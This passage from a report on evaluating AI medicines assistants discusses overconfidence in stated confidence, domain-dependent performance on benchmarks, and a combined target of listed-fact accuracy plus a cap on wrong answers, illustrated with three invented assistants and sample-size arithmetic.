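Stated confidence was generally too high, and this overconfidence did not reliably shrink in larger models. Ratings of effort best predicted failure on reasoning tasks, while ratings of confidence and ability were better predictors on recall tasks. Even with the best rating for each kind of task, failures were easier to predict in some domains than in others.

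The best of the seven ratings beat confidence alone by about 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average, but choosing the best rating after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its advantage. The differences between domains do not depend on that choice. Confidence works better for recall, which is mildly encouraging for the agency because most questions about medicines test recall. But a good result in coding or mathematics would be weak evidence about drug interactions.

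AA-Omniscience supports the same conclusion. Jackson and colleagues reported that when the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall. The net score combines knowledge with caution, so these differences may come as much from what the models know as from how well they judge what they know. Either way, an agency that bought the overall leader would not have had the best model for health.

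Calibration can also change when a developer trains a model further. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after learning to predict text, but less so after the training that made it an assistant. The agency therefore has to test the version that patients will use and repeat the test after each update.

### A combined target for the medicines assistant

A list can require knowledge of important facts, and a limit on wrong answers can discourage guessing about everything else. The agency can require both:

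- On the 2,000 listed facts, the assistant gets at least 95% right and stays within the panel's error limits for the dangerous ones.
- On questions about authorised medicines that are not on the list, it gets at most 1% wrong and may decline as often as it likes.

The table applies this target to three invented assistants, leaving aside the separate limits for dangerous facts.

| Assistant | Listed facts: right | Unlisted facts: right | Unlisted facts: wrong | Result |
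|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained hard on the list | 99% | 65% | 30% | Fails on unlisted facts |
| Extremely cautious | 60% | 20% | 0.2% | Fails on listed facts |
| Knows the list, declines when unsure | 97% | 55% | 0.5% | Passes |

A test of the list alone would have approved the first assistant, and a test of caution alone would have approved the second.

To write the unlisted questions, pharmacists could draw statements at random from the official leaflets of all authorised medicines and remove any already on the list. These private questions should include some about invented products, and enough about rare medicines to report a separate result for them.

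The number of questions determines how many errors the agency can allow. With a random sample of 2,000, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1% if the assistant gets at most 12 wrong. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test about 79% of the time, compared with 22% for the 299-question test that allows no errors. The larger sample requires another 2,000 reliable gold answers, so the combined target roughly doubles the work of checking answers.

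An assistant could meet the 1% limit by declining nearly every question. Suppose it declines 1,980 of the 2,000 unlisted questions and gets 12 of the other 20 wrong. It passes, although 60% of its answers are false. The agency should therefore also limit wrong answers as a share of the answers given, perhaps to 2%. The third assistant in the table would also pass this limit. Of all the unlisted questions, it answers 55.5% and gets 0.5% wrong, so about one in 110 of its answers is wrong.

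The agency can apply all of these limits without asking the assistant for a confidence percentage. The developer may need one internally to decide when the assistant should decline, and would want it to have high resolution so that declining removes many wrong answers and few right ones. Once the assistant is in use, the questions it declines will also help the agency improve the list. If patients keep asking about a combination the assistant won't discuss, a pharmacist can look it up and decide whether it belongs among the must-know facts.
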